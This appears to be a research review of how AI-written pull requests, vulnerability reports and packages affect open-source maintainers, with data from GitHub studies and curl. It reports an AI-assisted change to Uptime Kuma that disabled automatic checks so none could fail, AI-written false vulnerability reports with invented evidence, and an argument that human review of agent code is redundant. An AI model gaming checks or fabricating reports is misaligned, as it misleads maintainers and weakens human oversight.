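The researchers also did not observe who used AI. The merge rate for newcomers may have fallen because their work was worse, or because tired maintainers had become less willing to review strangers' work. Pull requests from late 2025 had also had less time to be merged when the researchers collected their data. In AI World's analysis, the share of rejected contributions fell as agents spread, which suggests that quality improved. But the fall could be because experienced developers were using agents on their own projects, where their work was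 likely to be accepted.

The data end in December 2025, but agents started about six times as many pull requests in September 2026 as in March. The study's estimate of a 6.8% increase may therefore be far too low for popular projects now.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Maintainers sometimes record their own verdict on a pull request, which is information that traces and forecasts lack. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in their titles or labels. They removed 173 false matches by hand, leaving the 1,786 cases discussed earlier. Maintainers merged 0.6% of these. The cases came from 76 repositories, and the median affected repository had four or five.

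Two projects supplied about 42% of the cases. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. These projects may attract more careless submissions than others, or their maintainers may label them more diligently.

The monthly number was tiny until the autumn of 2025. It reached 50 in October, fell back, then rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level in June and July. Some of this increase may come from the spread of the word "slop", which by 2026 gave maintainers a popular name for bad pull requests they would have closed without a label in 2024. But agents also started more pull requests over those months, so the change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

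The pull requests came from 1,074 senders, most of whom appeared only once. Senders disclosed the use of AI at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These figures don't measure how often AI users in general disclose it, because contributors who disclose their use and explain their work well are less likely to end up with a slop label, and a few of the labelled changes may not have involved AI. Senders protested in only 4.1% of cases, though many had probably stopped paying attention by then.

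Size did not distinguish these pull requests from ordinary ones. The median one contained a single commit and changed two files, the same as in the 2014 study of ordinary pull requests. Two-thirds mentioned an existing issue, so they at least appeared to address a problem someone had reported.

The reasons that maintainers gave were mixed. One pull request could have several, and these were the most common:

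| Maintainers' reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Change was pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |

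Transformers and Click account for more than three-quarters of the cases without a stated reason. Raskin and colleagues suggest that silence may be a sign of fatigue, but with so many of the cases in two projects, a local habit, such as a policy of not arguing with senders, seems at least as likely.

Some of the reasons describe clear faults. One contributor to Uptime Kuma, a tool that checks whether websites are working, submitted a change that removed the settings for the project's automatic checks, so that no check could fail. Other reasons concern the rules more than the code. Click's maintainers rejected one pull request under a rule against any use of generative AI. Under such a rule, even a correct and well-tested change can be given the label.

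The 1,786 cases are a lower bound on the number of submissions that annoyed maintainers. The search covered 10,000 projects, but fewer than 150 of the cases date from 2025. Afroz and colleagues estimated that 294 popular projects received about 27,000 more pull requests than expected that year. The difference is probably partly because many of the extra pull requests were acceptable, and partly because maintainers closed many of the bad ones without calling them slop.

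### What maintainers estimate

Surveys can include projects that don't use labels. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they estimated that about one in four pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three.

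The wording combines AI-written changes with bad ones, so the one-in-four figure includes good AI-written fixes as well as bad changes written by hand. Respondents also estimated the numbers from memory, and people tend to remember the submissions that irritated them. With only 234 respondents, the difference between large and small projects may be partly due to chance, though well-known projects plausibly attract more people who want a merged change for their profile.

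Large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects named code quality. About a quarter of maintainers had no specific check for AI-assisted code, and three-quarters used AI tools to help review submissions.

Respondents who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%. A 40% cut would raise the date library's capacity from 40 submissions a week to about 67, enough to handle the 60 that arrive in the first example. But respondents estimated the savings themselves, and the savings shrank on harder tasks. On the most complex tasks, about one in five developers said AI slowed them down.

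Six in ten contributors said that they read AI-written code line by line and test it fully before they submit it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Raskin and colleagues' cases suggest less care, but they may involve mostly different people. Someone who sends a change to a project they have never used is unlikely to answer a Linux Foundation survey, and a person who does answer has an obvious reason to claim good habits. Even if the six-in-ten figure is accurate, a large minority check less thoroughly.

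### Why the numbers differ so much

Suppose the date library receives 100 pull requests in a month. AI wrote 60 of them, and 40 of those show traces of an agent. Twelve of the AI-written requests are bad, as are eight of the 40 human-written ones. GitHub would count 40 agent-started pull requests. A maintainer answering a survey might remember the 20 bad requests and another five that merely looked AI-generated, and say 25%. The same maintainer may have labelled two as slop and closed the other bad ones without comment, so a search for labels would find two. Each number is accurate for what it counts, but none of them matches the 12 bad AI-written changes.

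The studies also cover different projects and periods, which makes them even harder to compare. GitHub's 40% figure covers its whole platform in one month of 2026. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 well-known repositories over two years, and the Linux Foundation's respondents described their own projects.

GitHub's count is the best evidence of how fast people are adopting agents, since no outsider can see as much of the activity, but it is weak evidence of the burden on volunteers. The forecast by Afroz and colleagues is more useful for judging that burden because it covers public projects that accept work from outsiders and compares 2025 with earlier years. The forecast doesn't rely on identifying AI use, so it could detect a change in the number and outcomes of pull requests even if every contributor hid their use of AI, but it can't show that AI caused the change.

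Labels are most useful for studying individual cases, because a researcher can open each pull request, read the maintainer's objection and judge whether it was fair. They are a poor way to estimate how common the problem is, since a project with no labels may have no slop, or its maintainers may not have time to label it. Surveys also reach projects without labels, and they are the only one of these methods in which researchers ask maintainers how they are coping. A maintainer's report of burnout is useful evidence about the review queue even if their estimate of the slop in it is wrong.

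All of the methods show an increase. Agents' traces and slop labels became much more common between late 2025 and mid-2026, the 294 popular projects received more pull requests than forecast, and most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey reported more contributions since generative AI became popular. The methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the increase. Its size for a typical volunteer project remains uncertain, and it may be small for the many little-known projects.

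Even a complete count of submissions would not show how much work each one takes to review or how carefully anyone checked it. GitHub reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of others, so reviewers may have slightly more to read in each. A high merge rate does not prove that changes were checked carefully, because the rate also rises when maintainers merge bad changes without noticing the faults.

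## How much AI-written code is accepted without review, and is it worse?

In a large sample of popular repositories, most pull requests from AI agents show no sign that a person reviewed them. But people comment about as rarely on human-written pull requests in the same projects. Many of the agent pull requests with no sign of review probably come from developers who ran the agent on their own project. Merged AI-written code does not have clearly more defects per line than human-written code, but there is more of it, so the total number of problems can still grow.

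### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of agent-written pull requests (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, AIDev also includes comments, reviews and a record of later events.

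The AIDev dataset identifies agents by traces such as a bot account or a branch name that starts with "codex/". Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests by hand. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%, the agent and a person had shared the work in 22%, and a person had done everything in 6%. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the dataset does not separate agents that acted alone from those directed by a developer. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the popular repositories, so averages mostly reflect Codex.

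### Who reviewed the pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts who commented on each of the 33,596 pull requests, then compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in repositories that had both.

| Who commented | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both | Human-written, repositories with both |
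| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| AI agents only | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People and agents | 4,034 (12.0%) | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| People only | 1,316 (3.9%) | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Total | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

Across all the popular repositories, 84% of agent-written pull requests had no comment from a person. In the repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people commented on the two at nearly the same rate, 30.1% for agent-written and 30.8% for human-written.

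About 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also counted messages like "thanks" as human review, so a comment from a person is weak evidence of careful checking.

The counts also miss some real reviews. They leave out maintainers who read a change and approved it without commenting. They also seem to draw on only one of AIDev's three tables of review activity. The total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the size of AIDev's table of general discussion, and the dataset keeps 28,875 formal verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables. If the counts do omit those two tables, they miss any reviewer who only pointed out a bug in a comment on the faulty line.

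Some of the pull requests without comments were never merged. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), maintainers merged 24,014 of the 33,596 pull requests. Even if none of the unmerged ones had comments, 11,039 of the merged ones, or 46%, had none either. People nearly always made the final decision to merge. In *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), agent accounts approved 54 merges, 0.24% of the total, and a person had already finished reviewing 33 of those.

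### How many come from one-person projects?

A missing review means less in a project with only one maintainer, who has nobody else to ask. AIDev records a project's stars but not its number of maintainers, so the share of single-maintainer projects can only be estimated indirectly.

The 100-star threshold doesn't reliably remove single-author projects, because a popular library can have one maintainer, though *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) treats it as a way to do so. Among licensed repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, *Will It Survive?* excluded those that were archived, had no releases or had fewer than two contributors. The excluded repositories held under 10% of the agent-written pull requests, so one-person projects can't explain much of the missing review in this group.

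One-person projects could explain more of the lack of comments elsewhere. Subtracting the second column of Duma and colleagues' table from the first leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests in the other popular repositories, and 74% of them had no comments. These make up 87% of the study's agent-written pull requests without comments. The study did not cover the other 96% of AIDev, which comes from repositories with 100 stars or fewer, where one-person projects are probably even more common.

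Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, against 51.2% of Copilot's. Developers typically give Codex a task and look at the result before opening the pull request, so many of the pull requests without review records were probably merged by the developer whose agent wrote them. The history doesn't show how many of these developers tested the code first.

Developers often skip review for code they wrote by hand, too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Human-written pull requests that nobody else had approved had a 61% chance of being merged, usually by their own author, compared with 12% for agent-written ones. With an approval, about 95% of both kinds were merged. In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled without approval. Four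 weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, got an approval within seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that.

### Review increased after mid-2025

The AIDev dataset only covers a period when coding agents were still new. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories until February 2026. All of them had at least ten stars and received pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

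The person who ran the agent did much of this review. The table shows the average across projects for the whole period, with each project weighted equally.

| Human review of merged pull requests | Agent-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

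Agarwal and colleagues point out that the second row can be read in two ways. The developer who ran the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent counts as a tool. For catching mistakes, the first reading is reasonable because a developer can review an agent's code as critically as a colleague's, but only one person has seen the code.

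Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. This makes sense if the aim is to check the riskiest changes first, although a wrong test can later let a bug through.

### What share of new code does AI write?

Traces can't reveal code that someone copied from a chatbot. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. They studied functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in the language Python.

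Most of the human-written examples dated from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. For each one, a language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. Because the human and AI versions did the same task, the classifier had to learn differences in how they were written. On new examples its AUC was 0.964, which means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

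The researchers applied the classifier to about 31 million functions. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the version of the study published in *Science* found that AI wrote about 5% of new Python functions by US developers in 2022 and 29% by the end of 2024. The shares in five other countries ranged from 12% in China to 24% in France. These figures include code in personal projects that few people use, and they predate the spread of coding agents. The classifier would need retraining for newer models, whose code may look different.

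More recent figures come from companies or from traces of AI use. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. In critical open-source packages, only 5.3% of commits have declared AI use. The gap partly reflects different ways of working, but undeclared use probably accounts for much of it, so the share for open source as a whole is unknown.

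*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for bot accounts alone would have found only 3.3% of them. A count based on AIDev's pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed the use of Claude Code. Some developers on those projects may be adding code directly to the repository, with no pull request for anyone to review.

### More defects per line, or more lines?

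People who call AI-written code worse can mean that it has more bugs per line, that AI adds so much code that bugs pile up, or that fewer people understand it. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose a software library normally gains 1,000 lines a year, containing five bugs. If AI raises that to 3,000 lines with the same number of bugs per line, the library gains 15 bugs a year. Even with half as many bugs per line, it would gain seven or eight, which is still more than before.

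*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the first two claims by studying Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compares changes over time in 806 repositories where someone added Cursor's configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025 with changes in 1,380 matched repositories without them. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, a change that appears only in the first group is probably an effect of Cursor.

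The gain in speed was large but short. Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, and the gain was gone after two. The problems lasted longer:

- Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% on average.
- Code complexity, a measure of how hard the program's logic is to follow, rose by 42%.

Both figures are totals, and larger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity. In a second model that held the amount of code constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the amount of code added. Greater complexity also slows later work. The researchers estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines of code it adds in the following month by 64.5%.

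Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, so the results show Cursor's effect beyond that of the AI tools already common at the time. A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much they used it, although the effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects with signs of heavier use. Cursor used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

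### What happens to the code after merging

Rahman and colleagues, who checked AIDev's labels, tested whether agents write throwaway code that developers soon have to change. They followed almost 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, comparing agents' code with human code in the same 215 repositories. When every pull request had equal weight, developers were about 17% less likely at any given time to change a line from an agent than one from a person. When every line had equal weight, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant.

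Bug fixes made up similar shares of the later changes, 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for human code. The study is good evidence against the idea that agents' code quickly needs replacing, but an unchanged line is not necessarily correct. It may be in a part of the program that few people use or that no one feels able to change.

Kraishan measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a change within 90 days of merging it. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, while the other three agents did not differ significantly from people. These rates are not fully reliable, because Kraishan counted any later commit that looked like a revert and touched the same file, even though it may have undone a different change. The Codex figure also comes largely from repositories that supplied no human-written pull requests, so comparing it with the human rate partly means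 comparing different projects.

The same study found suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues study whether developers repair AI's mistakes. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits with AI signatures, in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. The commits date from as late as March 2026, so they include code from newer models than AIDev does. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but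 rarely break it.

Liu and colleagues were able to track 464,900 problems, and 22.7% of them were still in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, which suggests that developers fix most problems early or leave them for a long time. One serious problem was in Firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites. Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the line 42 days later.

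AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study had no human comparison group, so neither this nor the 22.7% shows that AI does worse than people. The scan also covered every branch, including code that developers may never have merged, so some problems that seem to have disappeared may never have reached the main version.

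### Published vulnerabilities

Static analysis flags code that might be dangerous, whereas a published vulnerability is a flaw that someone has reported and described in a public advisory, usually with an identifying number called a CVE. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. It starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, uses the repository's history to find the commit that introduced it, and looks for an AI tool's signature in that earlier commit. Language models then check that the earlier commit caused the flaw.

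Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high severity. New cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The total is too low because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the team scanned came with a fix, and much AI-written code has no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated that the real number was five to ten times higher, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

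The tracker shows that serious flaws from AI tools get into released software, but it doesn't measure how often. Even a complete count would not show that AI-written code is less secure, because there is no figure for the same amount of human-written code to compare it with. Developers were also using agents much more by March than in 2025, which would raise the count, as would better tools for finding flaws.

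### Does anyone understand the code?

The evidence that fewer people understand new code is suggestive but indirect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from organisations that work on AI, human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. In Agarwal and colleagues' table, a second person took part in reviewing about a quarter of agent-written pull requests in the average project, compared with nearly half of human-written ones.

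AI reviewers don't fully replace human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked how the code worked and shared knowledge with each other. None of these studies tested whether maintainers could explain their own projects' code, which would measure understanding directly.

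### What stronger models change

Most comparisons with human code use agents from before August 2025, which are now far behind the best ones. Rahman and colleagues found no difference between Devin's code and people's over the whole period, but among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's code went unchanged for longer than human code. Devin may have improved, or users may have learned which tasks to give it.

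*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are already good enough to make human review redundant. It notes that the best agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems reported on GitHub. It also argues that compulsory human review creates a new bottleneck while giving only an appearance of safety. This second argument is somewhat plausible, because people often merge code without commenting on it.

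But reviewers check more than whether code solves the described problem. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), AI review tools did substantially worse than human reviewers and rarely raised concerns about design, documentation or ease of maintenance. The researchers think the tools often lacked information about the project's own conventions, which maintainers could write down for them. Newer models may also have closed part of this gap.

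The claim that AI-written code has more defects per line has the least support, even for older models, and better models will probably lower that rate. The total number of defects may not fall, however, because a project that adds three times as much code needs a defect rate two-thirds lower just to keep the number of new defects the same. Better models could either improve or weaken people's understanding of the code, since a strong model can explain unfamiliar code to a maintainer who asks, but it also lets people merge code without having to understand it.

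## Did better AI end the flood of false vulnerability reports?

By April 2026, the curl project had almost stopped receiving reports of invented vulnerabilities, but the growing number of accurate reports left its maintainers with more work than before.

Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written about the problem since it began, so the case is unusually well documented, though most of the evidence comes from him.

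### How the paid reports went wrong

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders can report flaws to software projects. It paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw and nearly $5,000 for a high-severity one. By October 2024, the project had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 (15.4%) as real vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024).

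The first AI-written false reports arrived in late 2023, and Daniel Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes two of them. One claimed that an unpublished security fix had leaked. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so his team closed the report quickly. The other claimed that some new code had a buffer overflow, where a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. This report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the flaw, then spent part of the day asking the sender where it was. He suspected that a language model was writing the answers but couldn't be sure.

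By July 2025, about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% were real vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). If the other 80% had been as good as before, about 12% of all reports would still have been real, so the slop that Stenberg could recognise does not explain the whole fall. He suspected that many of the other reports also came from AI but were harder to recognise. He also thought that researchers might already have found the easy bugs.

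The number of real vulnerabilities fell much less than the percentage of reports that were real. The team confirmed about 13 a year through the paid programme up to October 2024, and about 11 a year from then until it closed. Good researchers were still reporting flaws, but the team had to read far more reports to find theirs. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

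### Why a false report takes so long to refute

One working example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but to rule it out a maintainer may have to follow every path through the code that could lead to it. The claim may also involve conditions that nobody on the team has tried, since curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and its options can be combined in a huge number of ways. Some false reports included invented evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that cited a function that did not exist, a made-up debugging session and a crash that never happened.

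Projects usually keep these reports private so that attackers don't learn about a real flaw before there is a fix. This means other volunteers can't help check them. At curl, a security team of seven checked the reports, and each one took from a few hours to several days to assess (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). The team also had to put other work aside, because a real flaw could be urgent.

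Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take up all of that time.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gave a similar estimate for open source more broadly, two to eight unplanned hours per report, in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026). He said a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but some were now getting hundreds at once. Many senders could not answer follow-up questions, so maintainers had to investigate alone.

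If checking a report takes two to eight hours, finding one real vulnerability takes 13 to 53 hours when 15% of reports are real, and 40 to 160 hours when 5% are. Producing the reports costs very little. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time. Contrast Security sells security products, but its calculation is easy to check.

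Maintainers sometimes have to keep defending their decision after they reject a report. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that could cause harm only under very unlikely conditions, and the team declined to class it as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes over CVE numbers. MITRE asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the team, according to Stenberg's account on daniel.haxx.se.

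### What ended the false reports?

Three things changed within a few months. Curl stopped paying, it changed its reporting channel twice, and AI models improved.

| Period | Payment | Reporting channel | What arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Under 5% real vulnerabilities, much AI slop |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer reports, some AI slop |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate, 15–16% real, almost no AI slop |

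The figures for spring 2026 come from *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Curl had returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without paying for reports, because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports.

The change of reporting channel almost certainly doesn't explain the lasting drop in slop, because the table shows that the slop did not return after curl went back to HackerOne. The move to GitHub may still have contributed to the quiet February. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week*, his regular email to a public mailing list, on 12 February 2026 that it was too early to tell.

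The end of payments could well explain why the false reports stopped, since someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer hoping for $500 has little reason to do it for free. But payment can't be the whole reason for the flood. Other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in 2025, according to HackerOne figures that Stenberg published on daniel.haxx.se. Ending payments also doesn't explain why the number of good reports then increased.

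Stronger models explain that increase much better. AI tools were already finding real flaws while curl still paid bounties. In his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that such tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In his 20 December email, he counted twelve new reports on HackerOne, none of them confirmed. Good and bad AI-assisted reports were arriving together, so the sender's skill and choice of tool probably mattered too.

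By late 2026, reports often included a working reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. Writing one used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a bug, but a model can now do it after a prompt or two. This helps maintainers and lets a careful reporter discover that a claim is false before submitting it.

Other projects noticed the same improvement. etn.se's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with Stenberg in an online discussion. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects told him that they too were getting more and better AI-assisted reports. A change that only curl made can't explain this. The poll is weaker evidence about why the false reports stopped, because curl seems to have received more of them than most projects.

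Stronger models are therefore very likely the main reason for the increase in good reports. It is less clear why the bad ones stopped, because payments ended only about a month before the improvement. A project that had a similar flood and kept paying for reports would be a better test.

### Many reports are still mistaken

Invented bugs have disappeared, but many vulnerability reports are still wrong. In 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described an ordinary bug with no security risk, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se in November. If another 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, as in April, roughly 40% were neither. These probably included duplicates and behaviour that the documentation already explains. Such reports made up 66% of the total at the start of 2024, so this is a clear improvement.

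AI tools are better at finding faults than at judging whether the faults are dangerous. In May, someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, used it to scan curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to the project. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Three described documented behaviour, and the other was an ordinary bug.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it described. The 11% confirmation rate is not quite comparable with earlier rates because curl had tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities.

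### True reports bring more work

In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In late October it received about ten a day for a time, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. In one week in November it received eight, none of them a confirmed vulnerability. Most reports now arrive as public issues on GitHub, so the year's total is harder to count.

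Published vulnerabilities are easier to count. Curl had published 45 in 2026 by 18 September, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of that date, and it added 24 with its October release. Another 19 were due on 9 December, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 5 December, and would bring the year's total to 88. In May, the project had expected 55 for the year. It had published 188 in its whole history up to that month.

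For each confirmed vulnerability, someone has to agree on its severity with the reporter, write or correct a patch, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an explanation. The maintainers also copy many of the fixes into older versions for paying customers, which took 55 patches in October. Ordinary bugs add to the work. In September, the security company Aisle reported 160, many with suggested patches, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 25 September 2026.

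Duplicate reports have also become more common because several people run the same tools on the same code, as Linus Torvalds said when he complained about the Linux kernel's security list. Private reporting makes the problem worse, since senders can't see that someone else has already reported the bug. Keeping reports private may also achieve less than it used to, because attackers can probably also find a flaw that several researchers found with widely available tools.

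Curl responded by making most of the process public. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub. Stenberg mainly wanted to let more people help with the work. People can now also search for earlier reports before sending their own, though this prevents duplicates only if they do it. Public reports give attackers longer to use a flaw before the fix reaches users, so people still report more serious flaws privately.

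A serious report can also disrupt the project's schedule. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

The maintainers had already sought relief from this pressure by refusing all vulnerability reports in July, except from paying customers. Stenberg wrote that they felt relief within days and finally had time to review waiting pull requests. In his *Daniel's week* email of 23 August 2026, he described only a trickle of reports after the pause ended, but he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

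### What curl's experience suggests about code changes

The case supports one prediction of the queue model, that better submissions can still overload reviewers if enough arrive. It is much weaker evidence that careless pull requests will disappear as models improve. False reports to curl disappeared in the spring of 2026, but Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers were labelling more and more pull requests as slop in the same months.

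This may be partly because people can use a reproducer to quickly test whether a bug exists, but they have no similar test for whether a new feature fits a project's design or will be easy to maintain for ten years. Payment is also easier to remove than the other rewards for contributing. Curl could stop paying for reports, but a merged change will still appear on the contributor's GitHub profile.

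Curl's pull requests changed later than its security reports. In early October, Stenberg still said in his slides that the project had not seen a flood of them. By 24 October, he was saying that AI-assisted changes, of uneven quality, had risen steeply over the previous month. Some contributors sent long AI-written explanations, and he suspected they did not understand their own changes. Curl responded by limiting each person to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI.

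The extra contributions have also done some good. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 21 November 2026 that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Some were volunteers who sent fixes for publicly reported bugs, often with help from AI. Five newcomers each had at least ten commits merged. Stenberg was spending more time on reviews as a result, but he thought it worthwhile because the project was gaining developers. A project without a full-time lead developer might find it harder to give newcomers that attention.

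## How do unchecked packages spread through software registries?

Most packages use other packages, so unchecked code in a registry can reach people who never chose it. Suppose the developer of a booking website installs a calendar package, which uses a date library, which uses a time zone package. Programmers call these required packages dependencies, and the installer fetches them automatically. The developer chose only the calendar, but if the date library miscounts leap years, the website may too.

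A large program can have hundreds of dependencies. If each of 200 packages had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious unnoticed fault, the chance that at least one did would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Many of these faults would do no harm, because a program may use only a small part of each package. Malicious code is more dangerous because it can run during installation, before the program uses the package.

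AI agents now choose some of these packages. In *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, Staltz (2026) reports that Google searches for date pickers, the calendar part of a web form, have fallen by about 80% since 2024, while downloads of a popular date picker keep rising. He concludes that developers leave the choice to their AI tools, which he thinks mostly choose better than people do. The search figures are weak evidence that developers let AI tools choose, since some probably ask a chatbot for suggestions and still decide for themselves.

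### How fast are the registries growing?

By July 2026, npm held about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000. Staltz works for Socket, which sells package scanning and keeps its own copy of the registries. According to Socket's data, the number of new npm packages rose from about 40,000 a month in the second half of 2025 to about 100,000 a month by May 2026.

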